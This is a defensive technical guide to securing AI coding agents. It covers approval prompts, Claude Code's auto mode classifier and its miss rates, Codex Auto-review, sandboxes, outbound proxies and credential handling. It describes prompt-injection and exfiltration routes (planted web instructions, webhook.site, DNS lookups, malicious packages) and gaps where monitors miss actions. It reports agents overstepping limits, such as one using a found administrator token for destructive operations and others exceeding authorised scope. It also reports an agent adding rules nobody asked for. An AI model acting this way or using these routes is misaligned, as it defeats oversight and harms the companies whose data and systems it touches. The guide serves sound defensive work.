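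Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic engineering post put the figure at 93%. Users could approve this often without being careless. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a user who judged every request correctly would approve 99% of them.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they are evidently willing to refuse when they have something substantial to read. The gap between this rate and the rate for single commands suggests that people read plans more attentively. It doesn't suggest that they would notice a danger hidden in a plan, because a user may reject a safe plan simply because she would have solved the problem another way.

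Many users no longer see approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. It also found that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly the same. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A company that relies on its programmers to approve each command should check their settings, which may already let most commands run without approval.

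### What 1,053 testers caught

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode's classifier, the second model that checks actions, on the same commands.

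The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%), and the classifier blocked it in 937 (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
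| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both a person and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone and 76 points more than a person alone.

People helped least with the commands that the classifier missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) it allowed. They would have caught about 16 of those 116 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Some commands presumably looked harmless to both. A second reviewer who sees the same text tends to miss the same things, so one with different information is more useful to a company.

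The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic says developers using these prompts have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, so 50 is not extreme.

These figures come from the company that sells auto mode, and they probably understate what a careful person can do. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and someone who doesn't know a project can't easily tell which of its folders matter. The test may also have been easy for the classifier, because the commands the vendor swapped in probably had little to do with the task, whereas an overeager agent's worst actions tend to grow out of what the user asked for. Different testers may have seen the same command, so the 937 blocks may not be independent successes. The comparison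 also covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often either reviewer would have stopped a harmless one. Still, the effect of these problems would have to be very large to account for a gap of 75 percentage points.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

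This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode. People may well keep Manual mode for their most delicate work, where a mistake does more damage. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the software flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be the same in both modes.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts the agent's requests into three tiers: actions that cannot change anything, edits to the project's own files, and everything else. Only the last tier reaches the classifier. As Anthropic's engineering post and documentation describe it, a request passes through these steps:

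1. The harness applies the user's own rules, which allow, refuse or hold particular actions. It ignores any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows all Python commands, because those commands would otherwise skip the classifier.
2. The harness lets the agent read and search files, and edit files in the working directory. Some locations are exceptions, including version-control data, the files that a terminal runs at startup and Claude Code's own settings.
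3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the delegation of work to another agent. A fast filter answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter objects, the classifier considers the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

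A separate scan checks the files, web pages and other tool results that the agent reads. If one looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the scan adds a warning before the agent sees the text. The scan doesn't remove the text, so the agent can still be misled.

The classifier sees the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and removes tool results so that planted text can't reach the classifier directly. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to post the company's passwords to a web address, the classifier sees an upload that the user didn't ask for, even though it never sees the file.

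However, the classifier can't check facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or guessed it. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also saw the agent's messages and the tool results. When it saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

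When one agent delegates work to another, its instruction replaces the user's message, so everything the second agent does can look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the second agent starts and reviews the agent's work when it finishes. If the second review finds something suspicious, the first agent still receives the report, with a warning attached.

This kind of judgement can catch actions that a company would struggle to forbid in advance. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to grant a role with full administrative control. A fixed rule against that role would also have blocked people who needed it, but the classifier could compare the role with the request.

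### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic measured the classifier on real and synthetic actions, with and without the reasoning step:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

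The reasoning step cuts false alarms by a factor of about 20 but lets more dangerous actions through. That trade-off suits a programmer at her desk, who would soon turn off a reviewer that stopped one harmless action in twelve. Nobody is waiting for an agent that works overnight, so a company might prefer the stricter filter there, as long as the agent could still finish its work.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it rests on about 9 misses in 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic took these actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes actions that nobody noticed.

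In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier might treat that as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for somebody who already reviews every action carefully.

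Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and withheld another set. Anthropic then gave auto mode's classifier more information about its environment, such as whether a repository was public. After this change, auto mode caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

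Across both sets, which include attacks that Anthropic had studied, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the unseen attacks also started at 12%, the reported changes imply that their miss rate fell to about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks of the same kind. Anthropic warns that the 7% figure doesn't predict the miss rate in real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

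### When the request is ambiguous

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests with a clear purpose but an unclear scope. The requests covered four routine tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many items they might match and how much a mistake would matter. In one, the user remarked that her stale job for a certain ticket "could use attention". A fixed rule defined exactly which items each request authorised.

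The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions.

Part of the problem was that many actions never reached the classifier. The agent made 93 of its 253 changes by editing files in the project folder, and 51 of those edits were unauthorised. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in that folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the list instead. Anthropic exempts such edits from review because people can inspect them later through version control. Later inspection works for source code, but it comes too late for a file that another program acts on first.

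The classifier also missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions that it did review (70.3%). These misses are unsurprising, because identifying a job as a colleague's required the list that the agent had read, and Anthropic withholds tool results from the classifier. Ji and colleagues suspect that it judges mainly by scale, so it is more likely to flag a command that deletes many branches than one that deletes a single wrong branch. Their data give this some support, though they caution that the mix of jobs explains part of the pattern.

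The same model completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely with no permission checks and 42 with auto mode. Nearly all of the improvement came from tasks that involved restarting services, where auto mode stopped unauthorised restarts in production.

Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorised and unauthorised items side by side, and they say that the 81% is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. They tested one model, once per request, on simulated systems. Another model judged the actions and agreed with a human checker on 44 of the 50 that the checker reviewed. The results date from April 2026, and Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model. Its current default rules cover cases close to these, such as deleting a resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name, so the 70.3% may have fallen. But according to Anthropic's current documentation, most edits in the working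 directory still skip the classifier, so that gap remains.

The classifier's miss rate ranged from under 6% to over 80% across these tests. It does well when an action looks dangerous in itself, such as sending passwords to an unknown address, but badly when the danger depends on who owns the job or file, which the command doesn't show.

There is little other independent evidence. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger's August 2026 attack on auto mode succeeded in three or four of five runs, depending on the version, but five runs are too few to estimate a general rate. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) includes auto mode in a comparison of approval systems, but uses an OpenAI model as the classifier, so it does not test the combination Anthropic ships.

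### How Codex Auto-review differs

OpenAI uses its second model more sparingly. Codex works inside a sandbox, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that judges only requests to go beyond it, such as requests to run a command with wider permissions, open a blocked network connection, edit a file outside the permitted folders or visit a new website. Some calls to external tools also need review.

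The reviewer therefore handles fewer requests, and each one matters more, but the company depends on having set the sandbox's limits correctly. If the agent may write to a folder, Auto-review won't stop it from emptying that folder, whereas auto mode would usually send such a shell command to its classifier. Neither product reviews an ordinary edit to a project file.

Auto-review also sees more. It reads the user's messages and the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. It might therefore discover that job abc123 belongs to somebody else. But text planted in a tool result can reach the reviewer as well as the agent. Even so, Auto-review cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70% in the Trajectory Labs test.

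After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result by another route. As documented in May 2026, it interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer also checks the retry and may refuse it.

When too many routine actions need review, OpenAI recommends changing the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to let them through. For example, a company could give the agent write access to one extra folder, or allow the exact command that runs its tests. This is also good advice when the reviewer is a person, because needless prompts use up attention that the important ones need.

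### A command that looks ordinary

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to confirm actions, but points out that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study. He worries more about malicious packages whose documentation tells the agent to run a data-stealing program before the tests.

An approval step would have to catch this when the agent asks to run the program. The classifier would receive the user's request to run the tests and a command that appears to prepare for them. It wouldn't receive the documentation, and including it would only make the command more convincing. A person reading the approval prompt would have much the same information. Neither would have the program's code, which contains the harm.

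Auto mode's default rules cover part of this problem. The classifier blocks commands that download code and run it immediately, and allows the installation of packages that the project already declares. A stricter classifier could refuse every undeclared program, but it would also block many legitimate installations, and an attacker could still have a malicious package added to the declared list. Willison writes that he isn't sure how any version of auto mode could protect against such an attack. A reviewer who inspected the program's code might catch it. Otherwise, the company has to limit what the program can reach once it runs.

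### When nobody is there to ask

A scripted run, which a program starts without opening a conversation, usually has no user available to answer questions. The harness therefore needs a rule for every question it would have asked the user in an interactive session.

According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in current versions of Claude Code, whether in a terminal or the VS Code editor, start in auto mode unless somebody has chosen another mode. Scripted runs start in Manual mode, where the harness denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for approval. Before version 2.1.302, some scripted runs could start in auto mode, for instance when the developer had turned telemetry off. A company should set the mode explicitly so that an update can't change it.

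For automated pipelines, Anthropic offers a mode called `dontAsk`, which blocks every action that would normally require asking for approval. The agent can still read files in its working directory, run read-only commands, and take any action the developer has approved in advance. This is the most predictable arrangement because a gap in the list of approved actions leaves a job unfinished rather than letting an unreviewed action run. The list must still be narrow and exclude interpreters such as Python.

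A scripted run in auto mode has a classifier but no user to fall back on. Anthropic's engineering post described a design in which repeated blocks ended such a run. According to the current documentation, the agent now keeps working after repeated blocks, though the blocked actions don't run.

This matters because Anthropic had described the stop as a safeguard against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance of at least one success would be 43% in three attempts and 98% in twenty. Real attempts aren't independent, because a classifier that has refused one deletion will probably refuse a similar one. But an agent looking for another way to finish its task may find a version of the action that looks harmless. A company can restore the safeguard by having its own script count the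 refusals and end the run.

Claude Code handles missing answers more cautiously. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, the harness refuses the action. For commands that would delete something critical, such as the user's home directory, an interactive auto mode session shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown and refuses the command if nobody responds. After three such prompts expire, it refuses further commands of this kind immediately.

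Limits stated in the conversation are less dependable when the agent runs for a long time. If a user tells the agent not to publish anything until she has reviewed it, the classifier treats that as a reason to block publishing. But it rereads the conversation for each decision, so the limit can disappear when the harness replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a rule that denies the action, which stays in the settings whatever happens to the conversation.

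Codex can also run with approvals set to "never". Auto-review then has no approval requests to review, and the sandbox alone determines what the agent can do.

### When approval can replace a limit

Approval, like a more resistant model, makes harmful actions rarer but doesn't limit the loss from them. A company can therefore rely on approval alone where it could bear an occasional loss. If letting through even one harmful action would be unacceptable, the company also needs a limit enforced in software.

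The reviewer must also be able to see what makes the action harmful. Suppose the company left the mail agent's lookup tool open to all customer records and asked a clerk to check each reply. A reply with a delivery address would look normal, and the clerk would have to open the record to discover that the address belonged to another customer. A classifier that couldn't see the record would do no better. Ordinary software can compare the two customers' identities every time, so the company should restrict the tool and have the clerk review only questions software can't settle.

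Reviewing large refunds is a better use of her time. The harness can hold any refund above £50 and show her the order, the complaint and the amount together. If only a few arrive each week, she can read them properly. She may also know things that neither the agent nor a classifier does, such as that the courier lost a van of parcels on Tuesday.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although testers in its study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Those testers were answering one prompt after another in unfamiliar projects. The advice is reasonable if it means an engineer examining a few changes to a system she knows, with time to check what each will do. She would probably do much better than the testers, but the study didn't measure how much better, and a company shouldn't assume she would still do so when answering her fiftieth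 prompt of the day.

Approval by a second model suits cases where there are many requests and most dangers are visible in the request itself. It can stop an overnight coding agent from uploading to a public site while letting it carry on with its other work. It can't make up for a sandbox that gives the agent production credentials, because a harmful command may look the same as a routine one.

An agent can keep working while some actions wait for a person. The harness can refuse the few actions that need human judgement and record them for the morning. The mail agent could answer questions about deliveries all weekend and leave four large refunds for the clerk on Monday. Those customers would wait two days for their money so that the clerk could review the refunds first.

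## Sandboxes, network limits and credentials

A human reviewer or a classifier can wrongly approve a harmful action. Software can instead make the action impossible, so preventing it doesn't depend on a correct judgment at the time. For example, an agent in an environment with no internet connection can't upload a customer list, even if it reads a persuasive instruction to do so.

### Written rules and enforced limits

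Programmers often try to restrain a coding agent with a file of rules in the project folder, which the agent reads before it starts work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) set out to compare such a file with an enforced limit. It tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (an open-source agent, here running a DeepSeek model) on small projects that each contained a temptation. In some, the agent's request was denied when it used the permitted route, but a forbidden route would have worked. Others contained a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction to send out an access token, or a planted recommendation to install an unknown package.

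Dhuri turned off the agents' permission prompts. For the first three temptations, Dhuri also placed a gate between some of the agents and the simulated service they were using. The gate was ordinary software that checked each request against a fixed list and refused the forbidden ones.

Agents sent forbidden requests in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, and the gate refused all 11 requests. Two of those five runs had the rules file. In one of them, OpenCode attempted a destructive operation seven times, once with an administrator's token it had found in a backup file. In its closing report, it then cited the rules file, which required a second person to confirm such an operation. With no gate and a neutral file in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service refused them in three of those seven.

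The study can't show how much the rules file restrained the agents. Dhuri had planned to run them both with and without the gate, but a script error put the gate in front of every run for those three temptations, with or without the rules file. Attempts occurred in three gated runs without the file and two with it, a difference too small to mean anything. The file may have helped, because OpenCode used an access token it had found in all five relevant runs without the file and tried to use one in only one of five with it. The gate had a perfect record because it refuses whatever is on its list, but it would have let through any harmful request that Dhuri had not thought to include.

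The effect of a written rule also depends on how each model interprets it. In a separate set of ordinary programming tasks, one line of the file required certain requests, such as payments, to include a key that stops them from going through twice. Codex added this requirement to parts of the program where the task hadn't mentioned it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The scores of three other agents changed by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri accepts that Codex's interpretation was defensible.

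Many written security rules have no matching control to enforce them. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public rules files for Claude Code. Only about 4–16% of the security rules in the sample matched a control built into the product, depending on how exact the match had to be. This estimate covers only the rules that Yan's search method found, about two thirds of the security rules in the files. The permission settings have an exact equivalent for a rule never to run `npm publish`, which releases a package to the public, but not for a rule never to put customer secrets in logs, because enforcing it requires judging what counts as a secret.

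Yan points out that both rules look the same in the file, so the programmer can't tell from it which one software could enforce. A company can check whether each rule has a setting that would enforce it. It should use the setting where one exists and expect the agent to break the other rules occasionally.

### How a sandbox confines a program

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox applies its limits to these requests. The harness can't determine from the command `python report.py` what the script will do, but a sandbox doesn't depend on that, because the kernel refuses each forbidden request when the script makes it.

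NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends operating-system limits for this reason. The kernel also applies these limits to any programs that a command starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says the version-control tools, package managers and test runners that Codex starts inherit the same boundaries.

On a Mac, OpenAI's Codex runs commands under Seatbelt, a framework built into the operating system, with a profile that sets out what each command may do. On Linux, Codex uses Bubblewrap and seccomp together. Bubblewrap makes chosen folders read-only or missing for the command, and seccomp blocks selected kinds of system call.

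These mechanisms depend on the machine's setup. If bubblewrap is missing on Linux, Codex uses a bundled helper instead, which works only if the system allows ordinary users to create such restricted views. Codex shows a warning at startup if bubblewrap is missing or the helper can't create them. Nobody reads that warning in an unattended run, so the script that starts the run should test the sandbox first and stop if the test fails.

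Seatbelt, bubblewrap and ordinary containers all share the host computer's kernel. A container has its own files and programs, but code inside it can take over the whole machine by exploiting a flaw in the kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker would also have to break the software that separates it from the host. Small virtual machines that start quickly, called microVMs, make this practical for single tasks. NVIDIA recommends virtual machines where possible and notes that the extra delay is often modest compared with the time the model takes to respond. Virtual machines are most worthwhile when an agent runs code from strangers. For a company's own reviewed code, a container or an operating-system sandbox is often enough.

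A sandbox that lasts for months collects things worth stealing, such as saved passwords and code from earlier projects. NVIDIA suggests destroying it after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule. Using a fresh sandbox for every run also removes any files the agent created by following a planted instruction.

### Files the agent may read and change

A sandbox can limit which files an agent changes, mainly to prevent damage, and which files it reads, to prevent leaks. By default, Codex can change files only in the workspace, which is the current folder plus temporary folders such as `/tmp`. NVIDIA considers this kind of limit mandatory because some files outside the workspace, such as a terminal's startup file, run automatically and outside the sandbox.

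A programmer's home folder usually holds keys to other systems, and an agent that has read a key can copy it into a log or a proposed code change, even without network access. NVIDIA therefore recommends blocking reads outside the workspace, except the few that the sandbox needs to start. Users of OpenAI's Codex can block the agent from reading particular files, or files whose names match a pattern, and still let it edit the rest of the project.

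Some files inside the workspace also need protection, including the agent's own settings and its hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at certain moments. NVIDIA warns that hooks and local tool servers often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can write a hook may be able to escape. It says software should block every change an agent tries to make to these files, without letting the user approve exceptions. Users who want different settings would have to edit the files by hand.

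Codex keeps three folders read-only inside an otherwise writable workspace: `.git`, which holds the version history, and `.codex` and `.agents`, which can hold settings and instructions for the agent. OpenAI says it protects the last two when they already exist. A cautious company would create both folders before the run, or check that the agent can't create them.

### Outbound proxies

The simplest limit is to turn the network off, which is Codex's default for local commands. If a task needs some network access, the sandbox can block every direct connection and send traffic only through a proxy that checks each destination against an allowlist.

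Codex has one setting that lets commands use the network and another that turns on a proxy to restrict that access. The proxy is off by default, and turning it on has no effect if network access is off. If a company turns on network access and lists permitted sites but forgets to enable the proxy, commands can still reach the whole internet. Yan found a similar problem in Claude Code, where a list of allowed domains blocks nothing unless the developer or an administrator also turns on a stricter setting.

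If the proxy is on but has no allowlist, Codex's commands can't reach any outside site. An entry can cover one exact host or all subdomains of a domain, and deny entries override allow entries. The proxy also blocks addresses on the local machine and the private network by default, even when an allowed hostname resolves to one. This matters because internal services often accept any request from inside the company.

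OpenAI's configuration for its own staff, described in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), allows a Microsoft login service and OpenAI's domains, blocks a well-known site where anyone can post text, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

An agent can't leak a key it never had. Programs normally inherit environment variables from whatever started them, and these named values often include keys to paid services. Dhuri found after the study that the test software had left keys for four companies' services in every agent's environment. In one run, the agent listed its environment and printed all four keys. No agent used another company's key, but nothing would have stopped one from trying.

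NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with no credentials and adding only those the task needs. It prefers to keep even these out of the agent's direct reach by having a separate program issue short-lived ones on demand. If the agent must see a key, Willison advises using one for a non-production account with a strict spending limit, so a thief could do little with the key.

A tool can also hold the credential and use it on the agent's behalf. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) built a proxy that keeps the password for a company's database behind the boundary. The agent sends a typed request, and the proxy identifies the agent from information the agent can't change. It then applies the data owner's policy, narrows the query if necessary, and removes forbidden records and fields from the answer before the model sees it. Whoever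 configures the agent can tighten the data owner's policy but can't loosen it.

Millstone and colleagues compared this proxy with instructions in the prompt alone, using four models and simulated business software. They counted a trial as a failure if protected data entered the model's context or appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden action took effect. With the proxy, failures fell from 57.6% of trials to 0.2%. The agents also completed fewer tasks, down from 79.1% to 60.9%, but the share of trials that were both safe and useful rose by about 22 percentage points.

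The authors work for Redpanda Data, which has its own production version of the system. Their tests used no live services, and they report leaks that their filter missed. In four trials the agent reconstructed a protected value it had never received, and in another it drew a conclusion from the number of records left after filtering. Even after the filter removes a field, the remaining data may reveal its value.

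The mail agent's lookup tool could hold the database password in the same way, so the agent would never have the password and couldn't repeat it in a reply.

### Sandbox mode and approval policy in Codex

Codex controls these mechanisms through two separate settings. The sandbox mode determines what Codex's commands can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex stops to ask for approval. The table shows how the three main modes combine with the three common policies. Italics mark effects inferred from OpenAI's definitions.

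| Sandbox mode | `untrusted`: ask before commands outside a trusted set | `on-request`: ask before going beyond the sandbox | `never`: do not ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | Reads files and asks before almost anything else | Reads files and asks before edits, commands or network access | Only reads files |
| `workspace-write` | Edits files in the workspace and asks before untrusted commands | Edits and runs commands in the workspace, and asks before leaving it or using the network | *Edits and runs commands in the workspace, and can do nothing beyond it* |
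| `danger-full-access` | *Can do anything, but asks before untrusted commands* | *Can do anything, with no sandbox boundary to prompt a question* | Does anything without asking |

The policy `never` sounds the most dangerous but is usually the right one for an unattended run. It removes the questions and leaves the sandbox in place, so a forbidden action fails instead of waiting for somebody to answer. Two combinations are suitable:

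- **`read-only` with `never`** suits an agent that reviews code or writes a report. It can't change the files it reads.
- **`workspace-write` with `never`** suits an agent that edits code and runs tests overnight. It should work on a copy or under version control, so that the company can undo its edits.

The other policies are meant for when someone is at the keyboard. A company can use `on-request` overnight if Auto-review answers the requests, but then what leaves the sandbox depends on a model's judgement.

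Full access with the `never` approval setting is defensible only inside a container or virtual machine that supplies the missing limits. OpenAI suggests this setup when a container's configuration prevents Codex's sandbox from working. It warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials, and advises using it only with trusted repositories.

Session-wide approvals can weaken the suitable combinations. If a programmer approves some types of action for a whole session at six o'clock and leaves the session running, those approvals may stay in force all night. NVIDIA rejects saved approvals altogether, because one legitimate approval can enable a later attack. This stricter advice is right for unattended work, and the company can follow it by starting each run in a new session.

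Rules about commands are the other exception. OpenAI lets its engineers' agents run some commands outside the sandbox without approval, including ones that display proposed code changes and read the logs of running services. Although these commands only read information, a proposed change may contain a stranger's text and the logs may contain customers' data, so together they can give an agent two of the three ingredients of the lethal trifecta.

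The person who starts a run shouldn't be able to remove its limits by accident. OpenAI's administrators permit only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` modes, and staff can't override this requirement.

### Setup and work in the cloud

Codex can also run in containers that OpenAI manages, away from the user's computer. OpenAI divides each of these runs into two phases:

1. During setup, software prepares the environment. It can use the network to install the packages the project needs, and it has access to any secrets that the user has configured.
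2. The environment then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work. It has no internet access unless the user has enabled it.

Most coding tasks need the internet mainly to fetch packages, so an agent can often work after the connection has closed. This arrangement is a good defense against the malicious package that worries Willison. The agent can't download a data-stealing program once the connection is closed, and one that is already installed will find no secrets from the setup phase and have no connection for sending out the source code.

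The order of the phases doesn't protect the secrets during setup. A malicious package that runs code during installation can reach both the network and the secrets, with no agent involved. A setup script might also save a password in a file, where the agent could find it later. The company should pin the versions of the packages it installs and give the setup phase only the secrets it needs. If it turns on internet access for the second phase, it also needs an allowlist.

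### Permitted destinations that leak

An allowlist limits which machines an agent can contact, but many machines accept data from anyone. PromptArmor, the security company that found the problem, attacked Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own service by planting instructions that contained an attacker's key to that service. A proxy that checks only domain names can't detect this, because the key is inside the encrypted request.

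Willison reports that Google's Antigravity included webhook.site on the default list of sites its browser tool could visit. Anyone can create an address on webhook.site and watch the requests that arrive. PromptArmor made a web page that looked like a software guide and hid instructions in it, in tiny type, for the agent to put passwords and pieces of code into a link to webhook.site and open it.

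Before adding a domain to an allowlist, a company should check that outsiders can't receive data there. They can on code-hosting sites, file stores and most large cloud services. For packages, the company can run its own download-only mirror. For a service where outsiders also have accounts, a proxy can remove any other key and add the company's own, but it has to decrypt the traffic to do so. OpenAI's allowlist for its staff includes every subdomain of openai.com, so it may need a similar check on whose account receives the data.

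Domain names create further gaps, because a computer must translate each name into a numerical address before connecting. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the attacker's domain name points to a harmless public address when the proxy checks it and to a machine inside the company's network a moment later. Codex looks up each name and blocks those that point to private addresses, but OpenAI says this only reduces the risk. Eliminating it would require connecting to the exact address the proxy checked. OpenAI advises companies that expect such attacks to add limits at a lower level of the network.

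A DNS lookup can carry data out. If a program looks up a name made of a stolen password followed by the attacker's domain, the query reaches the attacker's name server even if the program never connects to that server. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to trusted DNS servers. Those servers also have to refuse names that aren't on the allowlist, because an ordinary DNS server would forward the query.

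### Checks that never run

A limit has no effect if the software doesn't apply it to the operation the agent uses. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by testing 11 open-source agents with malicious skill files. The researchers put a unique marker in each skill and counted a vulnerability only if the marker reached a sensitive operation and they could confirm the harm, such as a disclosed file or an executed command. With permissive settings, they found 104 vulnerabilities.

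They then repeated the attacks under the strictest approval settings that still worked without a user present. Eight of the agents had such settings, and these agents accounted for 89 of the vulnerabilities. Of those 89, 31 (34.8%) still worked:

| Reason the attack still worked | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The settings covered the operation, but the agent never checked them | 9 | Kimi Code CLI accepted rules against commands and edits but never loaded them (6). OpenClaw's default route for local commands skipped the check (3). |
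| The settings didn't cover the operation | 22 | OpenClaw checked commands but not its tools for reading and writing files (19). A search tool in Hermes Agent started a shell that its rule against all commands didn't reach (1). |

Attack survival varied widely between products. OpenClaw accounted for 22 of the 31 surviving attacks, while only 9 of 65 survived in the other seven agents. None survived in OpenCode, Cline or Mistral Vibe. The true number of surviving attacks could be somewhat higher, because 18 of the 58 that failed didn't recur, with no sign that a control had blocked them. Wang and colleagues used one inexpensive model throughout. A more resistant model might have ignored more of the skills, but the agents would still have lacked the same checks.

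The results also show why a sandbox helps underneath an approval system. None of the 11 agents turned one on by default. An operating-system sandbox around the whole agent would have confined the search tool's hidden shell. It would not have stopped the agent from reading files the sandbox allowed, and file disclosure was the least protected category, with 14 of 20 cases still working.

Isolation can also fail for an entire test environment. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

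### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

Most people who use an assistant will never configure a proxy, but Lockdown Mode gives them a ready-made limit on sending data. OpenAI began offering it on personal ChatGPT accounts, including free ones, in June 2026. Willison approves of it because its restrictions are deterministic. Fixed rules control which requests may leave, so a planted instruction can't get past them as it might if a second model did the checking.

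When ChatGPT reads a cached copy of a page, the website receives no request. So an attacker who set up a menu of links, like the one that extracted a user's name from Claude, would not be able to see which links ChatGPT opened.

Planted instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers, and a limit on sending data doesn't prevent other harmful actions, such as deleting a file in a connected service. OpenAI recommends the mode mainly for people at higher risk. Willison infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from extracting data, which seems right. A company that leaves an assistant running with private data should turn the mode on if its staff can work without the functions it removes.

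### Checks before leaving a run alone

A company can test most of these limits in an afternoon by attempting what the agent must not do. Codex has a command for this, which runs any program inside its sandbox. The tests should use the same machine, account and settings as the real run.

1. **Writing.** Try to change a file outside the workspace, the agent's own settings and a hook. All three attempts should fail.
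2. **Reading.** Put a dummy password in the home folder and try to read it from inside the sandbox.
3. **Network.** Try to reach an unlisted site by name and by numerical address, then look up an unlisted name without connecting.
4. **Permitted sites.** For each domain on the allowlist, find out whether an outsider could open an account there and receive data.
5. **Credentials.** List the environment variables that the agent will inherit. Remove every key the task doesn't need, and replace the rest with short-lived ones that have narrow permissions.
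6. **Other tools.** Repeat the forbidden actions through the agent's file, search and browser tools and any connected tool servers, because a limit on the shell may not cover them.
7. **Unanswered questions.** Request something that would normally need approval, and confirm that the harness refuses it when nobody replies.
8. **Afterwards.** Find out which programs will act on the agent's output before a person sees it, and whether they run inside the same limits.

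An update can change a default setting, so the company should have a script repeat the automatic tests before every run and cancel the run if any forbidden action succeeds.

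## Tracking untrusted data during a run

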